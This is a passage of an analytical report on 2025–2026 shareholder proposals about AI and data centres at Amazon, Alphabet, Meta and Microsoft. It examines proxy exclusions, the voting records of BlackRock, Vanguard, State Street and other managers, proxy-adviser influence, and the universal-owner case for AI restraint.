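The filers weakened their case by barely updating it. Their 2026 text said Amazon reportedly planned to spend almost $150 billion on data centres over 15 years, a figure from March 2024. By late 2026, according to SOC Investment Group, Amazon was on course for capital spending of about $220 billion in a single year, most of it on AI infrastructure.

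The National Legal and Policy Center cited the same growth in energy use but reached the opposite conclusion. In its 2026 proposal, it asked what the climate commitments had cost since 2019 and whether the board had reconsidered them. It wanted Amazon to compare its spending with the cost of the cheapest reliable power in each market. The board called that comparison impractical and potentially misleading. Shareholders rejected both proposals.

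#### Why it beat the proposals on AI governance

The 18.4% was the highest certified result for any AI-related proposal at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta in 2026, partly because of Amazon's share structure. Excluding Bezos's votes would raise it to about 21%, slightly below the estimated outside support of more than 22% for the matching requests at Alphabet and Meta. The training data proposals at those two companies also had more outside support.

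Comparing proposals within Amazon is fairer, because the same shareholders voted on all of them. In 2025 the data centre proposal won nearly twice as many votes as either the board oversight proposal or the data use proposal. Glass Lewis's explanation, that investors are reluctant to tell boards how to organise themselves, can account for only part of this gap. The data use proposal would not have changed the board's structure, yet its support was just half a percentage point higher than that for the AFL-CIO's board oversight proposal.

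Climate proposals were not guaranteed support either. A 2025 proposal for Amazon to count more of the emissions from the products it sells won 13.9% of the vote. This may be because it would have imposed a new measure, while the data centre proposal held Amazon to targets the company had chosen and advertised. Investors could support the data centre proposal without having a view on how companies should govern AI. The human rights proposals at Microsoft had a similar advantage.

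Data centres also matter to Amazon's profits, because the cloud business earns more than half of its operating income and can't grow without electricity. Jill Fisch, the law professor whom Raimonde interviewed, pointed to the financial risk that local opposition over power bills and water could delay or stop construction. That risk gives even investors who don't care about the climate a reason to want the report.

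Support nevertheless fell between 2025 and 2026, in line with a longer decline at Amazon. A proposal on warehouse working conditions won 22% in 2025, compared with 44% for a similar one in 2022, and support for reporting on plastic packaging fell from 49% to 13.5%, according to GeekWire (2025). The data centre proposal cleared the 15% it needed in its second vote to return, but in a third vote it would need 25%, or about 28.5% of the votes Bezos doesn't control. Unless support recovers, the next vote could be the last for some years.

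### Thirteen proposals, four on the ballot

Amazon received 13 shareholder proposals for its 2026 meeting. Filers withdrew two, Amazon excluded seven and it printed the other four.

In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals from its ballot, by Glass Lewis's count. SEC staff agreed that it could leave out five, filers withdrew three, and the remaining four went to a vote, making up half of the eight shareholder proposals on that year's ballot. By 2026 the staff had largely stopped judging such disputes, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon wanted to exclude went to a vote.

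| Subject of the excluded proposal | Amazon's main ground |
|---|---|
| Customer due diligence | Too little support for an earlier version |
| Plastic packaging | Too little support for an earlier version |
| Policies on human rights standards | Existing disclosures already did most of what it asked |
| Sale of a prescription medication | Too small a part of the business |
| Lobbying expenditure | Micromanagement |
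| Gender-based healthcare benefits | Ordinary business and micromanagement |
| Effects of government immigration rules | Ordinary business |

Only the customer due diligence proposal clearly concerned AI, but shareholders could not have known this from Amazon's proxy statement, which described it as a request about "the use of certain products and services". The American Baptist Home Mission Societies had asked the board to report cases in which sales of AI and cloud services conflicted with Amazon's own policies for responsible AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026). The proposal's examples were contracts with Israel's military and the US Department of Homeland Security, whose immigration enforcement had drawn protests.

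Amazon's lawyers argued that the new proposal covered substantially the same subject as the group's earlier ones, which shareholders had voted on in 2022, 2023 and 2024. After three votes, a proposal needs 25% support to return to the ballot, and the 2024 version had won 16.8%. The filers had asked about human rights violations in 2024 and now asked whether Amazon was following its own AI policies, but they were still worried that governments might use Amazon's technology to harm people. Amazon probably had the stronger argument under the rule as written.

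In *Resolution Rejections*, Grogan-Fenn (2026) also thinks SEC staff might well have accepted the two exclusions for low support. Both proposals could have returned under the SEC's older thresholds, which required only 10% support after three votes. Grogan-Fenn considers Amazon's micromanagement claims more open to dispute, although the staff had let five other companies exclude lobbying proposals in March 2025.

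The SEC sent Amazon letters saying it would not object to the exclusions. The letters did not amount to approval, because the staff had relied on the company's own account and had not examined whether its arguments were right.

Some investors responded by urging votes against directors. In a statement on PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026), they blamed the nominating and corporate governance committee, whose members they understood to be the board's three longest-serving independent directors. Amazon (2026) replied that it had followed the same process as in earlier years and had tried to negotiate withdrawals where possible. Its shorter list of exclusions supports this. But the SEC could no longer overrule Amazon's judgement, and filers had little recourse short of going to court. Every director nominee won a majority in May.

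The 2025 proposals on AI oversight and data use were not on the 2026 ballot. Neither was among the seven excluded proposals, so the filers must have either not resubmitted them or withdrawn them. That year the AFL-CIO's fund used its one permitted proposal to seek an independent chair, and the National Legal and Policy Center asked about the cost of climate commitments.

### Returns on AI spending

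SOC Investment Group announced its proposals on AI spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on 30 November 2026. It wants each company to disclose what it is earning on its AI investments. At Amazon, these include data centres, its own models and stakes in AI labs, chiefly Anthropic.

SOC Investment Group bases its case on the rapid growth of Amazon's capital spending, which rose from $4.6 billion in 2015 to about $220 billion in 2026. Over the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for new property and equipment, was minus $42 billion. Amazon also had $267 billion of commitments not shown on its balance sheet. Its shares fell 7% after it reported third-quarter results.

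SOC also wants Amazon to say how much future revenue would bring its AI returns up to the level of the past ten years. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that everything Amazon bought for $220 billion in 2026 wore out evenly over six years, and that shareholders wanted a 10% annual return on the original outlay. The investment would have to bring in about $59 billion a year after running costs, made up of $37 billion to recover the purchase price and $22 billion in profit. Outsiders can make such estimates, but they can't tell how far Amazon is from the target without knowing what its AI services earn.

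However, a single figure for all of Amazon's AI investments could mislead. The company's Anthropic shares are worth far more than it paid, and that gain could hide a poor return on data centres. The report would be useful only if it kept the categories separate.

This request does not cover whether AI harms the public, so Amazon could answer it in full without describing any safety tests. SOC Investment Group acknowledges on its website that frontier labs themselves see significant and perhaps existential risks to society, but it treats these risks as separate from investors' long-term returns.

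The two concerns can also conflict. Delaying a model for more testing costs money, and refusing a surveillance contract gives up revenue, so either could lower the return that SOC wants Amazon to report. If the report showed poor returns, Amazon might spend less and, as a side effect, slow the development of more capable models, but high returns would strengthen the argument for spending more.

Filers worried about the public often make a financial case too, because they need investors' votes. United for Respect wrote about turnover costs, and the American Baptist group warned of legal hazards. One way to distinguish the concerns is to ask whether proof that the harm cost shareholders nothing would satisfy the filer. Such proof would remove SOC's objection, but it would hardly reassure a religious group worried about surveillance or warehouse workers who expect software to decide whether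 they keep their jobs.

Amazon has not yet said whether it will put SOC's proposal on its 2027 ballot. It could argue, as it did about lobbying, that the request micromanages its disclosures. SEC staff would not rule on that argument because they stopped answering exclusion requests entirely in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026).

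## How BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and other large investors voted

BlackRock voted for one of ten AI proposals at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta between December 2023 and December 2024. Vanguard and State Street voted for none, although State Street abstained once. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), published by the research firm Morningstar Sustainalytics, compiles these votes from the records of 35 asset managers. Many of the other managers supported most of the proposals.

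### The three managers' record

| Meeting | Request | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | AI misinformation | Against | Against | Against |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI and human rights | Against | Against | Against |
| Meta, May 2024 | AI misinformation | Against | Against | Against |
| Meta, May 2024 | Human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | Against | Against | Against |
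| Alphabet, June 2024 | AI misinformation | Against | Against | Against |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | For | Against | Against |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | AI in the audit committee's charter | Against | Against | Against |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | AI for oil and gas | Against | Against | Against |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | AI misinformation | Against | Against | Against |
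| Microsoft, December 2024 | Training data | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, 2025 | All AI proposals | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | All AI and human rights proposals | At most one for | Gap | Gap |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, 2026 | All AI proposals | Probably none or one for | Gap | Gap |

A gap means the vote is missing from this table, not that the manager abstained. The missing votes should be public by now on Form N-PX, the annual filing in which American funds list their votes. But each fund reports separately, and funds under one manager sometimes vote differently. Stewart and Meng recorded how most of a manager's funds voted, and marked the manager as split if at least 40% went the other way. None of the three was split on any of the ten proposals.

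The later entries for BlackRock are inferences from its *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026. Worldwide, BlackRock supported one of the 318 shareholder proposals that it classed as environmental or social, counting abstentions as support. The four companies' printed ballots that year included sixteen AI-related proposals that would normally fall into this class, so BlackRock can have backed at most one of them. Its vote on adding AI to the charter of Alphabet's audit committee is less certain, because BlackRock classes changes to committee charters as governance, where it supported 13% of proposals.

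BlackRock used to support a far larger share of environmental and social proposals. It backed over 40% of them in 2021, about 21% in 2022, 7% in 2023 and 4% in 2024, according to ESG Dive. The figure fell below 2% in 2025 and to 0.3% in 2026, though the 2026 total includes Japanese proposals that BlackRock had previously left out. Most of this decline happened before the first vote in the table, so BlackRock already rarely supported such proposals when shareholders began filing AI proposals at these companies.

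### The reasons they gave

BlackRock gave the same one-sentence reason for opposing six of the ten proposals, saying that the company already provided "sufficient disclosure and/or reporting regarding this issue" or was improving it. The six dealt with misinformation at three companies, advertising at Meta and training data at Microsoft. For the proposal on oil and gas, BlackRock listed several possible objections: the request was unclear, too prescriptive, outside shareholders' purview or too constraining. Filers couldn't have learned from either explanation what to change to win BlackRock's vote the following year.

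BlackRock's one vote in favour is hard to reconcile with the others. On 29 May 2024 Meta's shareholders voted on a request for an independent assessment of how its AI-driven advertising affected human rights, and nine days later Alphabet's shareholders voted on a nearly identical one. BlackRock opposed the Meta proposal because it considered the company's disclosure sufficient, but supported the Alphabet proposal because doing so "may accelerate company's progress on material social issues". Meta had published a human rights report in 2022, which might explain the difference, but BlackRock didn't mention it in its stated reasons.

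Stewart and Meng quote no reasons from Vanguard or State Street, and they note that American managers explain their votes less often than European ones. They don't explain why State Street abstained on the training data proposal at Microsoft, which was the only sign of hesitation from either manager in the ten votes.

According to Stewart and Meng, no manager opposed an AI proposal on the grounds that the issue was financially unimportant, but one of their own quotations contradicts this. Schroders, a British manager, rejected a request about automation at the restaurant chain Chipotle partly because it saw no "material risks for the workforce" in the near term. At the four technology companies, though, the opponents Stewart and Meng quote mostly said that the company was already dealing with the problem or that the request went too far. Investors there don't seem to have rejected the proposals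 for being about too minor a subject for a board.

BlackRock's reasoning had changed little by 2026. It said most of the environmental and social proposals it opposed concerned risks that companies already had processes to address. One was a request for Lowe's, a home improvement retailer, to report on the privacy risks of sharing sensitive customer data with other firms. This resembles the requests about AI and personal data at Alphabet and Meta, and BlackRock may well have rejected those for the same reason.

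BlackRock does vote against boards on other subjects. In the same year it supported 87 of 664 governance proposals, many of them meant to strengthen minority shareholders' rights, and declined to support about 9% of director elections. Its main reasons for opposing directors were lack of independence, executive pay, board composition and too many outside commitments, not poor oversight of AI.

### Investors that supported some of the proposals

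The same ten proposals divided other large investors:

| Investor | For | Against | Split, abstained or no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz Global Investors (Germany) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Aviva (UK) | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Aberdeen (UK) | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Principal (US) | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Legal & General (UK) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Norges Bank Investment Management (Norway) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Northern Trust (US) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
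| Geode (US) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| BlackRock (US) | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| State Street (US) | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Vanguard (US) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

These counts come from Stewart and Meng's published voting table. Across all fifteen of their proposals, which also cover companies such as Apple and Netflix, the European managers supported 77% on average and the American ones 30%. Those averages give every manager equal weight regardless of size, so they are a poor guide to how many votes a proposal received. Five American managers supported none of the fifteen: Vanguard, State Street, Goldman Sachs, Dimensional and Dodge & Cox.

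A manager can run index funds and still vote for AI proposals. Legal & General and Northern Trust manage large amounts of index money, and Geode runs the index funds that Fidelity sells. Fidelity's other funds, whose managers pick stocks, disagreed with Geode on three of the seven proposals for which both have a record. They supported the misinformation proposal at Microsoft in 2023 and the misinformation and advertising proposals at Alphabet, while Geode opposed all three.

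Legal & General and Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, each supported six of the ten proposals but disagreed on four. Norges Bank voted for both misinformation proposals at Microsoft. Legal & General opposed them, and by 2024 was calling the company a leader in its disclosures. Legal & General supported the training data proposal at Microsoft and the proposal for a board committee at Amazon, both of which Norges Bank opposed. Norges Bank rejected the training data request because it saw no "significant gaps" in how Microsoft managed or reported the risk.

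Aberdeen's explanations show more clearly what might change an investor's mind. In December 2024 it opposed the misinformation request at Microsoft because the company had just published its first transparency report on responsible AI, which described in detail how it measured and managed such risks. At the same meeting it supported the training data request because Microsoft had only pledged in the report to prevent copyright infringement, without giving a detailed strategy. A company could respond to that objection by publishing the strategy.

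Stewart and Meng's 35 institutions include no American public pension funds, so this comparison doesn't cover them. Some of these funds file shareholder proposals. New York State's pension fund, for example, filed the request for an independent chair at Microsoft's 2026 meeting, but that doesn't show how it or its peers voted on AI.

#### Norway's two votes at Microsoft

In November 2025 Norway's wealth fund held about $50 billion of Microsoft shares, or 1.35% of the company. It announced that it would vote against the proposal on human rights due diligence (Skjeseth, 2025, *Norway*). But it supported the other human rights proposal, on operating in countries with poor human rights records, and opposed Satya Nadella's re-election as chair (Adomaitis, *Norway wealth fund to vote for human rights report at Microsoft AGM*). It also opposed the proposal on AI for oil and gas because it found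 no significant gaps (Norges Bank Investment Management).

The Norwegian fund's decision to support only the proposal on high-risk countries can explain the whole difference between the two human rights results. Its 1.35% stake carries about 100 million votes, and that proposal received only 70 million more votes than the one on due diligence. If the fund had supported both, due diligence would have come out slightly ahead. The gap is therefore poor evidence that investors in general cared more about data centres in Saudi Arabia than about customers misusing AI.

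### The $1.15 trillion effort at Alphabet

In spring 2026, a coalition of more than 40 investors pressed Alphabet to explain how it oversees governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Zevin Asset Management led the group, whose members manage $1.15 trillion, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026). After Alphabet opposed Zevin's proposal on the subject, the investors wrote to the company asking to meet its management. Shareholders voted on the proposal on 5 June.

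Marcela Pinilla of Zevin told Nolan that investors wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its technology, and whether Google would step in if it found misuse. The investors had become more worried in 2025, when Google dropped a pledge not to pursue weapons and some surveillance technology. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, another member, feared that Alphabet would struggle to recruit talented people, because many students had promised not to work there while it held such contracts.

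The figure of $1.15 trillion greatly overstates the coalition's voting power because it includes all the assets these firms manage. They directly held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of a company worth $4.4 trillion. That is roughly 6 million shares, less than 1% of the votes the proposal received. The investors expected to lose and hoped the pressure would lead Alphabet to review its practices.

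Norges Bank announced that it would support the proposal, and it probably cast far more votes than the coalition. If it held the same percentage of Alphabet's Class A shares as it did of Microsoft (1.35%), it cast about 79 million votes, at least thirteen times the coalition's total. It publishes its voting intentions before meetings, so other investors can take them into account. BlackRock keeps its intentions private, and explains in its *2025 Global Voting Spotlight* (2025) that it does not see influencing other investors' votes as its role.

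A large sovereign fund and dozens of smaller investors supported the proposal, but it won only 6% of all votes and perhaps 18% of votes outside Class B shares.

### Which investors make up the 38%?

Nobody can tell from a total which managers voted for a proposal. About 38% of Alphabet's outside votes went to the 2026 proposal on training data, on the assumption that every Class B share opposed it. If the three largest index managers held a fifth of the Class A shares, they cast 1,165 million of the 4,013 million outside votes, leaving 2,848 million for everyone else. The same result could have come about in very different ways:

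| How the three managers voted | Votes for from other outside investors (millions) | Support among those investors |
|---|---|---|
| All against | 1,511 | 53% |
| All for | 346 | 12% |

If the three managers voted against the proposal, 53% of the remaining outside investors supported it, compared with 12% if the managers voted for it. The true figure should be much closer to 53%, since BlackRock opposed nearly all social proposals that year, and Vanguard's and State Street's earlier votes suggest that they opposed this one too. An exact figure would require all three managers' votes.

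Stewart and Meng estimate that 54% of Meta's independent shareholders supported a 2024 proposal requesting a report on AI misinformation. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all opposed it. At 2026 turnout, a fifth of the Class A shares would amount to about 28% of the independent votes. If the three managers cast that percentage in 2024, other investors cast the remaining 72%, and about 75% of those investors' votes (54 ÷ 72) supported the proposal.

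Support for the training data proposal at Microsoft fell from 36% in December 2024 to 13% a year later. BlackRock and Vanguard had opposed the 2024 version and State Street had abstained, so none of them had support to withdraw. If State Street switched from abstaining to opposing, that would have lowered support by two or three percentage points. Other investors must account for the rest of the drop, and some may have been following a proxy adviser.

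### What ISS and Glass Lewis recommended

The proxy adviser ISS has supported some recent AI and human rights proposals and opposed others:

| Proposal | ISS | Glass Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 2025: human rights due diligence | For | Against |
| Microsoft 2026: human rights due diligence | Against | Against |
| Alphabet 2026: training data | For | Gap |
| Meta 2026: training data | For | Gap |
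| Alphabet 2026: AI misinformation | Against | Gap |
| Alphabet 2026: government misuse of its services | Against | Gap |
| Alphabet 2026: AI in the audit committee's charter | Against | Gap |

GeekWire reported the advisers' positions on Microsoft's 2025 proposal, and *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) gives ISS's positions at Alphabet and Meta. Glass Lewis's published analysis of the 2026 votes at the big technology companies covers the results but not the firm's own advice.

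At Alphabet, the training data proposal was the only one of these four that ISS supported, and it also did best with outside shareholders. It won about 38% of their votes, compared with 29% for the next highest, the misinformation proposal. Social proposals at Russell 3000 companies also did better with ISS's support in 2026, averaging 34% with it and 10% without it, according to the law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). Cooley points out that this is a correlation. ISS may recommend proposals that investors would have liked anyway, and the nine-point gap between the two Alphabet proposals is much smaller than the 24-point average difference.

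The reasons that managers publish for their votes are better evidence of advisers' influence. Allianz, Candriam and Principal explained their votes for the training data proposal at Microsoft in identical words. Allianz and Legal & General also used the same sentence about Chipotle, apart from the spelling of "labour". They may have copied it from a common source, most likely an adviser's report. BlackRock says it does not follow any adviser's recommendations.

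By Westcott's count, ISS recommended voting for 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024 but only 10% in 2025. Over the same period, average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell by more than half. The three index managers' votes can't explain much of that fall, because they had opposed nearly all of the 2024 proposals too. The change at ISS may explain part of it, though ISS still backed the training data requests at Alphabet and Meta in 2026, when support for those requests was as low as the year before.

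A change in ISS's own policy may also partly explain its reversal on the due diligence proposal at Microsoft. For 2026, ISS stopped generally supporting human rights proposals and began to judge them case by case. Westcott thinks the new wording mostly described what ISS was already doing. Even so, ISS advised on the second filing under a different policy, so investors who read the reversal as a verdict on Microsoft's reforms could be mistaken.

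SOC Investment Group organised a protest vote against Amazon directors over the proposals missing from the 2026 ballot. ISS also endorsed these directors, who received between 90% and 94% of the vote. Westcott's review describes these figures as votes against the directors, which must be a mistake, since every director won.

### Could the three managers have passed a proposal at Microsoft?

The best-supported human rights proposal at Microsoft's 2025 meeting, on data centres in high-risk countries, received 27.5% of the 5.12 billion votes for and against. The three managers held roughly 20% of all 7.43 billion Microsoft shares. Because the two percentages have different bases, adding them to get 47.5% does not show that the proposal would still have failed with the managers' support.

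A fifth of all shares is 1,486 million votes, or 29% of those cast. If all three managers had opposed the proposal and then switched, the calculation would be:

(1,407 + 1,486) ÷ 5,120 = 56.5%

So the proposal would have passed. This assumes that the managers voted all their shares against it, that they would have switched together and that nobody else would have changed sides. The result depends on the size of their combined holding:

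| Combined holding | Votes switched (millions) | Support after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,115 | 49.2% |
| 18% | 1,337 | 53.6% |
| 20% | 1,486 | 56.5% |
| 22% | 1,635 | 59.4% |

The proposal needed another 1.153 billion votes to pass, so the managers could have passed it if together they held more than 15.5% of Microsoft. They hold about 17% or 18% of Nvidia, and a similar stake in Microsoft would have been enough. No manager could have passed it alone. A manager with 8% of the company would have raised support only to 39%, while two with 8% each would have raised it to just under 51%.

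The weakest assumption is that all three managers voted against this proposal. BlackRock supported one social proposal in the Americas that year, and its published totals don't rule out that it was this one. If BlackRock owned 8% of Microsoft and had already voted in favour, switching the other two managers' 12% would have raised support to only 45%. BlackRock probably didn't support this proposal, since the four companies' sixteen proposals were a small fraction of those it considered, but Vanguard's and State Street's votes are also missing.

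If all three did vote against the proposal, most of the other votes were against it too. Other shareholders cast about 3,634 million votes, of which 1,407 million, or 39%, were in favour. The three managers could have passed the proposal by supporting it, but it would have failed if they had abstained. By contrast, at Meta in 2024 most of the other outside investors wanted the misinformation report, but Mark Zuckerberg's votes would have defeated it even if the three managers had backed it.

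### Clients who choose a voting policy

Fund managers don't control the votes of all the shares in their index funds. Since January 2022, BlackRock's Voting Choice programme has let some clients choose a voting policy for their part of a fund. By June 2026 it was open to clients with $3.96 trillion of the $8.79 trillion that BlackRock managed in index equity. Clients with $923 billion had chosen a policy, which is 23% of the eligible money and 10.5% of the total. The rest of the eligible money stayed with BlackRock's own policy. Vanguard and State Street also let some fund investors choose a voting policy.

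A client who joins the programme picks a general policy that applies to thousands of companies, and can't vote on one AI proposal at Microsoft while leaving everything else to BlackRock. Take-up figures don't show how the clients' shares were voted, because a client may choose a policy that is more or less favourable to management. The programme has little effect on any single result. If BlackRock held 8% of Microsoft and 10.5% of those shares followed clients' choices, that would be about 62 million votes. Switching all of them from against to for would have raised support for the 2025 human rights proposal by 1.2 percentage points.

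BlackRock has also created a separate policy for funds and accounts with explicit climate goals. It started in July 2024 and covered $208 billion of index equity by June 2026. The policy could matter for proposals on data centres and emissions, but much less for those on training data or misinformation.

BlackRock now has two stewardship teams, which set their policies separately. One votes on behalf of the index funds, and the other works with the managers who pick stocks. More than 90% of the public equity BlackRock manages is in index strategies, so the index team still controls most of its votes.

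These changes make it less safe to assume that a manager votes its whole holding as one block. At BlackRock, client choices and the climate policy together cover about 13% of index equity. If the same were true of all three managers, and they had switched the other 87% of their Microsoft votes to support the 2025 proposal, it would have passed with 52.8%. BlackRock says its standard policy covers more than three-quarters of its public equity. If the three managers had switched exactly three-quarters of their votes, the proposal would have narrowly failed with 49.2%.

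## Why large index managers seldom support AI proposals

An AI disaster that damaged the whole economy would hurt index fund investors through nearly every company they own. That seems a good reason for fund managers to favour caution, but BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast thirty votes on the AI proposals of 2023 and 2024, and only one was in favour. The managers may doubt that caution benefits their investors, have little to gain from pressing for it, fear the legal and political consequences, or think the proposals are poor.

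### The case that diversified owners should want restraint

James Hawley and Andrew Williams, in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), helped to popularise the idea of the universal owner, an investor diversified enough to own part of the whole economy. If a factory saves money by polluting a river, its shareholders gain. But a universal owner also holds shares in the fisheries and water companies downstream, and may lose more on those than it gains on the factory. The law scholar Roberto Tallarita, describing the argument in ProMarket (2022) before criticising it, wrote that index funds "hold the entire economy".

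In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2019) concluded that diversified shareholders might rationally vote to make one company earn less, even though corporate law generally assumes that all shareholders want each company to earn as much as it can. Condon later used this argument to explain why large investors had pressed fossil fuel producers to cut their emissions.

Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, reached a similar position by reasoning about risk. Owning many companies protects an investor from one company's failed product, but not from systematic risks, such as a financial crisis, which affect all the companies together. Since index investors have already diversified away most other risks, Gordon argues that their managers should use stewardship to reduce the systematic ones, and suggests climate change, financial instability and social instability. AI isn't on that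 list, but an AI-enabled cyberattack that closed the banks for a month would fit the definition.

#### When restraint would pay

Take the saver from the start of this subject, who has $10,000 in a fund that tracks the American market and about $2,000 of it in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Suppose that stricter safety testing delayed new models and lowered the value of these five companies by 5%. The saver would lose $100, or 1% of the fund. Suppose the testing also reduced the chance of a disaster that would destroy part of the whole fund. On average, the saver comes out ahead if

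reduction in the chance of disaster × part of the fund lost > 1%

The saver's average gain or loss then depends on both numbers, which are invented here:

| Part of the fund a disaster would destroy | Chance falls by 0.5 points | Chance falls by 2 points | Chance falls by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$90 | −$60 | $0 |
| 50% | −$75 | $0 | +$150 |
| 90% | −$55 | +$80 | +$350 |

An investor with all $10,000 in the five companies would lose $500 from the same testing. If a disaster would destroy half of either portfolio, the testing must cut the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points for that investor to break even, and by 2 points for the index saver. Diversification therefore makes restraint more attractive, as the theory predicts, but 2 points is still a large reduction to expect from a testing policy.

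The break-even reduction is larger if AI would also make other companies more profitable. If the delay took 1% off the remaining $8,000, the saver would lose another $80 and the break-even reduction would rise from 2 points to 3.6. A manager who expects AI to raise profits throughout the economy can therefore oppose restraint and still take the danger seriously. But the table counts only average gains and losses in money. Most savers would pay something extra to avoid losing half their pension, and they could also lose their jobs or their lives in a disaster on that scale.

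Competition is another reason. If Microsoft slowed down alone and its customers moved to Alphabet, a fund that owns both would lose little, but the danger might barely change. If the customers moved to a developer outside the fund, the fund would lose money for the same small gain in safety. Restraint is most effective when all the leading developers adopt it together, but an investor who tried to arrange that would face antitrust problems.

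Fisch (2020), commenting on Gordon's paper, asked whether investors are already compensated for systematic risk, since risky shares sell for less and so tend to return more. If they are, reducing the risk would raise prices once and lower returns afterwards. This is a good question about ordinary market swings, but it has less force for a disaster that permanently destroys businesses, because avoiding one raises the average outcome as well as making it more certain.

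In the AI proposals on these ballots, shareholders asked for much less than restraint, usually a report. If a report cost Microsoft $10 million, that would be about 0.0003% of the company's value, so even a tiny chance of preventing serious harm would justify it for a diversified owner. The direct cost to investors can't explain why the managers voted against such requests, although a board might also object that a report exposes the company to lawsuits or helps its competitors.

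### What the manager earns

A manager's income depends on fees, which rise only slightly when its investors do well. Bebchuk and Hirst argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that this gives index managers strong incentives to spend too little on stewardship and to defer too much to company executives.

*Index Fund Stewardship* (2018) expresses the first half of the argument as a formula. A manager that charges a fraction α of the assets it manages collects α × ΔV when its stewardship raises their value by ΔV. It loses money on any effort that costs more than that. The average fee (α) on American equity index funds was about 0.10% a year.

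Consider a manager with 8% of Microsoft, a holding worth $264 billion when the whole company is worth $3.3 trillion. Suppose that better oversight of AI raised Microsoft's value by 1%:

1% × $264 billion = $2.64 billion for the funds' investors

0.10% × $2.64 billion = $2.64 million a year for the manager

If the manager spent $100 million to achieve this, its investors would do very well, but the manager would lose most of the money. At a fee of 0.03%, its extra income would be about $0.8 million a year. The formula slightly understates the manager's income, because the manager collects its fee every year that investors stay. Over ten years at the higher fee, it would receive about $26 million before discounting, which is still only 1% of what its investors gained.

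Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) conclude that competition between managers is typically too weak to correct their incentives. Every rival fund that tracks the same index also gains from the rise in Microsoft's value, so the manager that did the work has higher costs and no better returns to advertise. Guerdon Associates' *Index funds' passive investment in stewardship* describes the likely result, in which each fund leaves the work to the others.

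The calculation is more favorable when a risk threatens everything the manager holds. BlackRock runs $8.79 trillion of index equity. Reducing by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a disaster that would halve the value of that equity would be worth $4.4 billion on average to BlackRock's investors, and about $4.4 million a year to BlackRock. That would pay for a small team of AI specialists. But BlackRock could never be sure that the team had reduced the chance at all, and its competitors would share the benefit.

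Low fees explain why managers don't file AI proposals or campaign for them, but not how they vote, because a vote in favour costs no more than a vote against. To explain the votes, Bebchuk and colleagues point to managers' wish to win business from the companies whose shares they vote. A company that employs thousands of people needs someone to run its retirement plan, and may prefer a manager that hasn't opposed its board. BlackRock has also invested its clients' money in the AI boom. Bernd (2026), in *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*, describes it as putting millions into data centres and the gas plants that power them.

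These motives are real, but they don't explain why BlackRock's support for environmental and social proposals collapsed between 2021 and 2024, when the way it earned its money hardly changed. They also don't explain why Legal & General and Northern Trust, which run large index funds too, backed many of the AI proposals.

### Tallarita's objections and the replies

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, doubts that index funds would do much about climate change even if their managers tried to protect the whole portfolio. Most companies, including most carbon emitters, are private or have a controlling shareholder, so index funds can't influence them. The same is true of much of frontier AI, since OpenAI is private and founders control Alphabet and Meta. However, far fewer companies build frontier AI than emit carbon, so influencing Microsoft or Amazon alone would matter more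 than influencing one oil company.

Tallarita also points out that index funds bear only a fraction of the cost that climate change imposes on society. Many of the people an AI disaster would harm own no shares, and a death lowers a fund's value only through lost sales or labour. A manager that looked only at its investors' portfolios would accept more danger than the public should. Defenders of the theory can concede this, since they need to show only that diversified owners want more caution than other shareholders do.

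The objection about conflicts between funds is harder to answer. One manager runs dozens of funds with different holdings. In the example above, a technology fund with 60% of its money in the five companies would lose 3% from stricter testing. If a disaster would halve the fund's value, the testing would have to cut the chance of disaster by 6 percentage points for the fund to break even, three times the cut the whole-market fund would need. Vanguard's Extended Market ETF, which owns none of the five, would lose nothing directly and would share in the protection. It has the clearest interest in restraint at Microsoft, but it can't vote there because it owns no Microsoft shares.

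Two other law professors, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, objected that directors owe their duties to one company and to its shareholders in their role as shareholders of that company, and arguably may not sacrifice its profits to benefit what some of them own elsewhere. Gordon (2023) replied that courts already let boards accommodate one kind of investor, the controlling shareholder, and asked why fully diversified investors should be different. In the Sinclair Oil case, a parent company made its subsidiary pay large dividends, which left the subsidiary short of cash, and used its portion of the money to look for oil elsewhere. The court allowed the dividends because every shareholder received a proportional payment. This limits the comparison, because shareholders who own only Microsoft would receive nothing in return if Microsoft gave up profit to protect the rest of the market.

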